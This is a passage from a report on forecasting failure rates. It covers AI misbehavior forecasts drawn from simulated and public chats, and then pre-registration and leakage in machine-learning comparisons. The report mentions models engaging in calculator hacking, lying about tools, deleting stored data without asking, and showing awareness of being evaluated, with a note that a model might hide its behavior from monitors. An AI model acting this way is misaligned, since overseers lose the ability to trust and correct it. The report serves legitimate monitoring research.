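The published figures allow this calculation for nine content categories. The geometric mean error was a factor of about 1.6 for the previous rate, 1.5 for simulation and 1.4 for the combination. This comparison is small, was made after the outcomes were known, and excludes calculator hacking and the other misalignment categories. But it suggests that a developer can use the previous rate and simulation together.

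A developer also has to choose which past conversations to use. Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Changes to the models' instructions during deployment may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations could improve the simulation. Doing so may also improve forecasts based on the previous rate.

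### Behaviors with no past rate

The previous-rate baseline is hard to beat while behavior is stable. It fails when a new model does something its predecessors did not, because there is no past rate to carry forward. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, Williams and colleagues calculated the previous rate as

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

where K is the number of cases found in N replies. For a behavior absent from 200,000 replies, this gives 0.25 per 100,000, however common the behavior turns out to be in the next model. And the formula only applies to behaviors that someone has thought to count.

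Calculator hacking was such a behavior when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and it then reached the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new problems on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that the search would have found calculator hacking before release. This result is the strongest case for simulation over a base rate, although it rests on one common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

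The results were consistent with the third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no common new misbehavior. The team searched its production sample and found no new type. The 0.003% limit depends on the assumption that the search would catch any behavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times would be about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new types, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. But nobody knows whether the search catches every behavior that appears at least ten times, especially if a model hides what it is doing.

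Neither method can forecast very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulation at about one case in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and it might not have appeared in the previous model's record either. Developers still need tests that try to provoke such failures.

### Replacing private conversations with public ones

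Outside researchers usually have neither a company's conversations nor its past failure rates, so they can't use the previous-rate baseline. WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, is a partial substitute. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by guessing.

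*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. The predictions are too imprecise for planning a review team's staffing, but they can separate failures that occur once in a thousand replies from those that occur once in a hundred thousand.

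They also ranked the five models within each category, where knowing that some failures are more common than others does not help. The predicted and observed rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. On the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, so the method can find some failures that did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

The predictions were much worse for six categories linked to agents and tools, including fabricated facts and lying about tools. By one measure, errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, probably because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work. Grading without access to the models' private reasoning, as outside researchers would usually have to do, raised the average error in the misalignment categories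 only from 3.6 to 4.0.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and their WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. But Sheahan and Carroll had no production failure rates for other companies' models, so this agreement does not show how often those models fail in real use. It may only mean that both methods measure general model quality.

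### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish simulation forecasts, but it reports in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A forecast that nobody can score gives no evidence about how well the method works, so developers need to keep a working copy of the old measurement procedure.

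OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It based this forecast on comparing one simulation with another, to cancel out shared errors. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. For the other categories, the forecast was close to the previous-rate baseline. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one category in ten could appear to change by chance.

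OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts a larger change. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and used another language model to imitate the tools, since an unreleased agent could damage real systems. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

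However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Serious flags were still about 57% less common with GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Only counts from real use can show whether serious misbehavior fell by half or whether a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

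### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Forecasting failure for a whole deployment, such as the chance that a hospital's new chatbot will cause a serious incident this year, would require a base rate across many deployments. Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, but calculating a rate also requires the number of systems in use or the amount of use. If reported incidents rise from 200 to 300 a year while use triples, the database would show a 50% increase even though the number of reported incidents per use has halved.

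The numerator is uncertain too. The monitor run by the OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers hazards as well as incidents. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is included because the model being launched could cause serious harm, although none had been reported. That is useful for people who follow risks, but anyone who counts entries as failures would count this launch as one. News coverage also favors famous companies and dramatic events, so the number of entries can rise because journalists are paying more attention.

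### Why project-failure rates disagree

Surveys of AI projects give percentages, but they measure different things. The often-quoted figure that more than 80% of AI projects fail appears in a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, which took it from earlier estimates. RAND itself interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which can't establish how often they do.

The most quoted figure from 2025, a 95% failure rate, comes from a report by MIT's NANDA project. The report is based on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. It found that 60% of organizations had considered custom AI tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a lasting benefit. The 95% therefore includes organizations that never ran a pilot, and the failure rate among those that did was 75%.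 About 40% of organizations successfully used general-purpose chatbots, according to the report.

The consulting firm Gartner's figures are forecasts. In 2024 it predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial, and in 2025 that by the end of 2027 they would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects. The forecasts also cover dropped projects rather than system failures. A company may drop an accurate chatbot because it costs too much, or keep one that often gives wrong answers.

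These percentages can all be roughly right for their own reference classes, but none is a sound base rate for how often a working system will make mistakes. OpenAI's production counts for GPT-5.4 come closer because the number of replies checked is known. At the observed rate, a million replies would contain about 350 cases of calculator hacking, few of which would reach a news-based database. But the counts cover only two weeks of one company's chatbot, depend on a grader's judgment of single replies, and don't measure how many of the flagged replies harmed anyone.

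## Pre-registration and hidden test data

OpenAI's researchers registered their hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before checking them against its real conversations, so readers can tell which forecasts came before the outcomes and which corrections came after. Without such a record, readers of a comparison between a rate table and a learned predictor have to trust the researchers' choices about what counts as a failure, which runs to include, how to score the forecasts and how much effort to put into each method. Researchers who make these choices after seeing results can favor either method, often without meaning to.

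Pre-registration and hidden test data are useful safeguards. In pre-registration, researchers record a time-stamped analysis plan before they see the results it covers. Hidden test data are outcomes that an organizer withholds until everyone has submitted their forecasts.

### How choices tilt a comparison

A result can change greatly even when the data and the model stay the same. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread, using every post from February 2015 that linked to one of the 100 most popular websites. Their model's only input was how well the same person's earlier posts had spread, so it was close to a table with one row per person. They varied the task (predicting the number of re-posts, or only whether a post would pass some threshold), the filter for unpopular posts, and the metric.

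A researcher who calculated the AUROC on part of the data could call the predictions extremely accurate, while one who calculated R² on all of it would find that 60% of the variance remained unexplained. Hofman and colleagues later used this work to contrast nearly 100% accuracy with an R² of about 35%, a difference that also comes from the choice of data and metric. None of these analyses is wrong, but a researcher who tries several and publishes only the most impressive one misleads readers.

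Some versions of a prediction task give the predictor more information than others. Many researchers watch a post spread for a while before predicting its final reach, which gives much better results than predicting from the start. Both tasks are called "predicting cascades", but only predicting from the start could help explain why posts succeed. Predictions of agent failure vary in the same way, depending on whether the predictor sees none of the run or its first 20 turns.

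In the worked example of 1,000 agent runs, the three-row table had an AUROC of 0.857. Leaving out the 300 medium tasks, perhaps because their difficulty labels seem unreliable, raises it to 0.894. Leaving out the 500 easy tasks, perhaps because nobody needs a warning about them, lowers it to 0.740. Both filters sound reasonable, and someone who had seen the results could choose the one that supported their argument.

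Tuning only one of the two methods has a similar effect. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a learned predictor on the test runs and reports the best one will probably overestimate its performance, for the same reason as the clinical reviews that took the best algorithm from each study. The researcher could instead favor the base-rate table by trying 20 ways of grouping the tasks and leaving the learned predictor on its default settings.

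### Leakage in civil-war prediction

Leakage can make complex models appear to outperform simpler ones when they don't. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked for this in political science, where several papers had reported that methods such as random forests predict civil war far better than logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared their complete code and data.

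Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12 papers, the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. Three had problems with imputation, the filling in of missing values with estimates. One imputed the training and test data together, and the other two wrongly reused a dataset with imputed values. If an imputation procedure estimates a country's missing income partly from whether war broke out there, the estimate contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The fourth paper used variables that were proxies for the outcome.

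With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected the regressions as well, but the complex models fitted the false patterns more easily. The regressions were also at a disadvantage because political scientists had designed them to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

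A separate re-analysis, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, found a different fault in one of the same four papers. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the others. The paper used a single round of cross-validation both to choose the random forest's settings and to estimate its accuracy. The estimate was too favorable because the chosen settings happened to suit those parts of the data.

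Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. The right-hand column below gives an example of each that could occur with agent runs.

| Type of leakage | Possible example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | A team scores a rate table on the runs it used to calculate the rates |
| Preparing training and test data together | It fills in missing values using averages over all runs |
| Choosing features on all the data | It keeps the words that best separate failures from successes, test runs included |
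| Duplicates | The same run appears in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include a tag that engineers add after a run fails |
| Using the future | The rates include runs that took place after the one to be predicted |
| Related cases on both sides | Runs of the same task appear in both parts, although the team wants to predict failures on new tasks |
| Unrepresentative test data | The team leaves out runs with disputed results |

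Leakage can also favor the table. Suppose a table has one row per task and three runs in each row, and every task has a true failure rate of 30%. If the team scores the table on the runs it used to calculate the rates, the expected Brier score is 0.14, compared with 0.28 on new runs. A constant forecast of 30% would score 0.21 on both, so leakage makes the table look better than the constant forecast when it is worse.

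Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers in a review of legal prediction. The list can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because it includes only reviews that found some. It also counts 48 of the 71 clinical studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, though some of those 48 were counted only because their validation was unclear.

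### Weak baselines and unreported defeats

A comparison without leakage can still use a baseline that is too easy to beat. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from physics. Engineers simulate air and water flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change across space and time. Standard solvers are accurate but slow, and many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

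McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of such networks with a standard solver. The network was faster in 76 of them. They then checked whether these 76 articles followed two rules. The first was to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster when it can be less accurate. The second was to use a standard solver that is efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. Those that followed both tended to report smaller gains.

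They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In one article, a speed-up of about 1,000 times shrank to seven times. In another, a network that had seemed 24 times faster turned out to be ten times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on fairly simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

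Researchers also seem to leave out comparisons in which their method would do worse. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles about another kind of network, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 8% of these articles mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract, and only 12% did so anywhere in the full text. In contrast, 80% of the 76 articles in which the network outperformed a standard solver mentioned it in the abstract. Someone who read all the published comparisons would therefore overestimate how often the networks outperform standard solvers.

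Researchers who argue for simple methods are tempted instead to choose a weak learned predictor or give the simple method extra information. Shi and Assunção acknowledge the second problem. Their difficulty score uses other models' results, so they call it a diagnostic rather than a practical predictor.

### A protocol in two phases

Pre-registration comes from fields such as medicine and psychology, where researchers state a hypothesis and a statistical test before collecting data. That format doesn't suit predictive modeling well, because researchers can't specify the final model before training some candidates. Hofman and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register the problem before any training (phase A) and the chosen model before any testing (phase B). Their template uses predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic as an example.

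| Phase | What the researcher states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Question and outcome | Which passengers survived, as a yes-or-no label |
| A | Inputs | All 11 features, with an automatic procedure for selecting among them |
| A | Data | A random 20% for testing, without cases that have missing values |
| A | Metric | AUROC, for instance |
| A | Baselines | Logistic regression with the same features |
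| B | Method and settings | A random forest of 100 trees, with the random seed |
| B | Any earlier access to the test data | None |
| B | Secondary analyses | Accuracy by gender and class |
| B | Changes since phase A | Dropped sex and age from the features |

Before phase A, researchers may check for missing values and look at the range of each variable, but they must not examine how the features relate to the outcome, since that could influence how they define the problem. Between phases A and B, they can train and adjust as many models as they like, comparing them on part of the training data. They use the test data once, after phase B.

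Phase B allows changes to the plan if the researcher declares them. In the Titanic example, a reader would learn that the model lost two features during training and could judge whether that matters. The registration also separates planned analyses from later discoveries, which researchers can still report as exploratory.

### Six students try it

Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six PhD students who did machine-learning research. In 90-minute sessions, the students used a 2016 survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors to predict depression among American teenagers. They received the training data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable without learning which ones were related.

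Two of the six students used a question about general happiness, which had the fewest missing answers, and the rest chose other outcomes. Several wanted to leave their options open and needed reminders to commit to a plan. One registered a method for filling in missing values, later decided that another was better, but kept to the original because of the protocol.

At the end, the researchers asked what each student would do if the test accuracy were lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that involved going back to the test data. One would have tried a smaller network, another different settings and combinations of features, and the third would have used the test accuracy to see whether changes had helped. If these students reported the improved score without explaining how they got it, readers would take it for an honest test.

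The students were answering a hypothetical question, and none of them reused the data. With six participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the protocol reduces bias. It does show that people can fill in the forms and still misunderstand their purpose, since two of the three who said they would have reused the test data had also praised pre-registration. The sessions left out the question about baselines, so the study provides no evidence on whether registration leads to fairer baselines.

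### Registered reports

A registered report is a stricter form of pre-registration. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

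*An Excess of Positive Results* looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Less biased reporting is a plausible reason for the lower rate, but researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

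Parapsychology offers an unusual check on pre-registration, because most scientists believe that the effects it studies, such as telepathy, do not exist. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers from an early trial of the format, found that 28.4% of the tests in unregistered papers were statistically significant, compared with 8.4% in registered ones. If there are no real effects, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. Only the rate in registered papers is consistent with that (its 95% interval is 4.0% to 16.8%).

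The registered report format does not seem to lower the quality of research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and no worse on any of the 19 criteria, which included novelty and creativity.

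Most of this evidence comes from psychology and concerns plans that a journal had reviewed and accepted. The evidence for time-stamped plans that no journal reviewed is less consistent. This is unsurprising, because researchers can abandon an unfavorable study without publishing it, and reviewers may never compare the paper with the plan.

Machine-learning researchers have tried the stricter format too. For a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, they submitted protocols without results and ran the experiments after acceptance. The workshop proposal, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that rewarding only improved benchmark scores leads researchers to omit negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains the papers, including one on how to choose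 the first examples for people to label when training a neural network.

A second workshop followed in 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* calls the first a successful pilot and mentions requests to repeat it. The workshops showed that the format can work in machine learning, but they did not measure its effect on bias because they did not compare registered papers with ordinary ones.

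### Hidden outcomes and the Fragile Families Challenge

If the organizer keeps the test outcomes secret, some pre-registration promises become unnecessary, because nobody can adjust a model to outcomes they do not have. The organizer also chooses the outcomes and the metric for everyone. The NIJ challenge on reoffending and a larger competition about children's lives both worked this way.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The researchers had finished collecting data from when the children were 15 but had not yet released them. They asked other researchers to predict six outcomes measured in that round: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's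 material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organizers split the remaining outcomes into two sets. Teams could upload predictions at any time, and a leaderboard showed their scores on the first set. A team that uploads many versions can end up fitting its predictions to that set, so the final ranking used the second set, whose scores nobody saw until the end.

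The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², with the average of the training data as the baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, that average is the base rate and R² is the Brier skill score. The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. So for eviction, the best entry's Brier score was about 5% lower than the base rate's.

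The organizers had also prepared a benchmark, a linear or logistic regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate. The comparison slightly overstates the best entries' lead, because the organizers used the same hidden data to pick the best entry and to measure its accuracy.

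This comparison is fairer than most because the teams had the benchmark's four variables along with thousands of others. Any advantage of the benchmark over an entry must therefore come from simplicity or good judgment, not extra information. Hiding the outcomes made the scores in both competitions trustworthy, but the NIJ contestants had a weaker baseline to beat because the naive tables left out prior arrests.

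The theory of small cells and noise gives two reasons for the result. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, or roughly one family for every six variables. Much of what happened to the families may also have been impossible to predict from these data. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely helped. All the teams had trouble with the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades.

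The task was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the training outcomes came from the same period as the hidden ones. The teams were predicting outcomes for other families in that period rather than future outcomes, so drift between the training and test data could not affect the scores.

### A model registration for agent runs

A company can use both safeguards by registering its plan and then testing on runs that have not happened yet. Suppose a team has logged its coding agent's runs since January, including repeated attempts at the same tasks. Each day the team gives the riskiest tasks to human engineers, and it wants to know whether a learned predictor would pick them better than its rate table does. On July 1, before any training, the team files phase A of its plan.

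| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a learned predictor rank tasks by risk of failure better than the rate table, by enough to matter? |
| Failure | The agent's final code does not pass the nightly tests. Crashes and timeouts count as failures. |
| Split by date | January to April for fitting, May and June for choosing settings, August to October for testing |
| Missing outcomes | The agent attempts every task during the test months, even those that engineers also take on |
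| Time of forecast | Before the run starts |
| Rate table | One row for each task type and model, with shrinkage towards the model's overall rate |
| Learned predictor | Any method that uses the task's text, the repository, the model and the table's own forecast |
| Past outcomes | Both methods may use every outcome known on June 30 and none after that |
| Tuning | Up to 50 trials for each method on the May and June runs |
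| Primary score | The learned predictor's AUROC minus the table's, over all test runs |
| Uncertainty | A 90% interval from 10,000 resamples of whole tasks |
| Margin | 0.02 |

On July 31 the team files phase B, which lists the learned method, its settings and random seed, the final rows of the table, and the number of trials each method received. It also includes any changes to phase A and secondary analyses, such as Brier scores or a test of whether the first ten turns of a run improve the within-task AUROC.

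The split by date matches how the team would use the predictor and lets some drift affect the test. Both methods get the same past outcomes, so neither can win by having a better record of earlier attempts. AUROC suits this decision because the number of free engineers changes from day to day, so the order matters across much of the ranking. A team that budgets for the expected number of failures should use the Brier score as its primary metric and choose a margin on that scale.

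To resample by task, the team draws tasks at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test data contains. It includes all the runs of each task it draws and recalculates the difference in AUROC. After 10,000 rounds, it discards the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the differences, and the range of the rest is the interval. Resampling single runs would make the interval too narrow, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. In Shi and Assunção's repeated runs, differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes. At that level, 1,000 runs, ten on each of 100 tasks, estimate the overall failure rate about as precisely as 170 unrelated runs would.

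With a margin of 0.02, the team ignores a difference of up to two correctly ordered pairs in every 100 pairs of one failure and one success. Shi and Assunção used the same margin and a 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. They corrected for making 50 comparisons, which a team with one primary comparison does not need to do. The right margin depends on the costs, so a learned predictor that is expensive to maintain should have to outperform the base rate by more.

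Finally, the team states what it will do after each possible result.

| 90% interval for the learned predictor's lead | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.02 | The learned predictor is better by enough to matter | Use the learned predictor |
| Entirely between −0.02 and 0.02 | The two are practically equal | Keep the table |
| Entirely below −0.02 | The table is better by enough to matter | Keep the table |
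| Anything else | Undecided | Keep the table for now, and say that the test did not settle the question |

The last row prevents the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two methods are equal. An interval from −0.01 to 0.06 includes zero, but it also includes a lead large enough to be useful.

The team should also check in advance that it will have enough data. If the two methods are equal, the standard error of the difference in AUROC must be no more than about 0.007 for the team to have an 80% chance of concluding that they are. The team can estimate the standard error from the May and June runs and, if it is too large, plan a longer test before seeing any test results.

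### What registration cannot fix

Pre-registration does not fix a bad outcome measure. If the nightly tests miss a certain kind of bug, both methods will learn to predict which code passes the tests, and readers can infer little from the comparison about which code works. Likewise, a detector study that labels answers by word overlap will give high scores to detectors of long answers, even if every step was registered.

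Registration cannot prevent drift either. The test above shows which method was better from August to October. If the company replaces the agent's model in November, the learned predictor may no longer be the better method, or the table's rates may become outdated.

A pre-registered plan also does not make up for too few cases. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil-war model whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and it was not significantly better than any of the four models it was compared with. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons. Bulut pre-registered his test of early signals in reasoning, but without an equivalence margin, and his standard error was roughly eight times the largest that a margin of 0.02 would allow.

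The safeguard also depends on researchers' honesty. One of the six students noted that a researcher could register a plan and then depart from it without anyone noticing, and another suggested automatically logging each step of the analysis. Hofman and colleagues propose a lighter version in which researchers save both forms, with time stamps, in the same repository as their code, but someone still has to compare the forms with the published results.

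Public benchmarks pose a harder problem because the data may no longer be new to anyone. A researcher who has read several papers on SWE-bench Verified has some idea of which features predict failure, and a plan written afterwards will reflect that knowledge. If the learned predictor is a language model, its training data may have included the tasks and their solutions. Hofman and colleagues expect pre-registration to be most useful where new data are hard to get, but in those cases it is also hardest to be sure that nobody has seen the test data.
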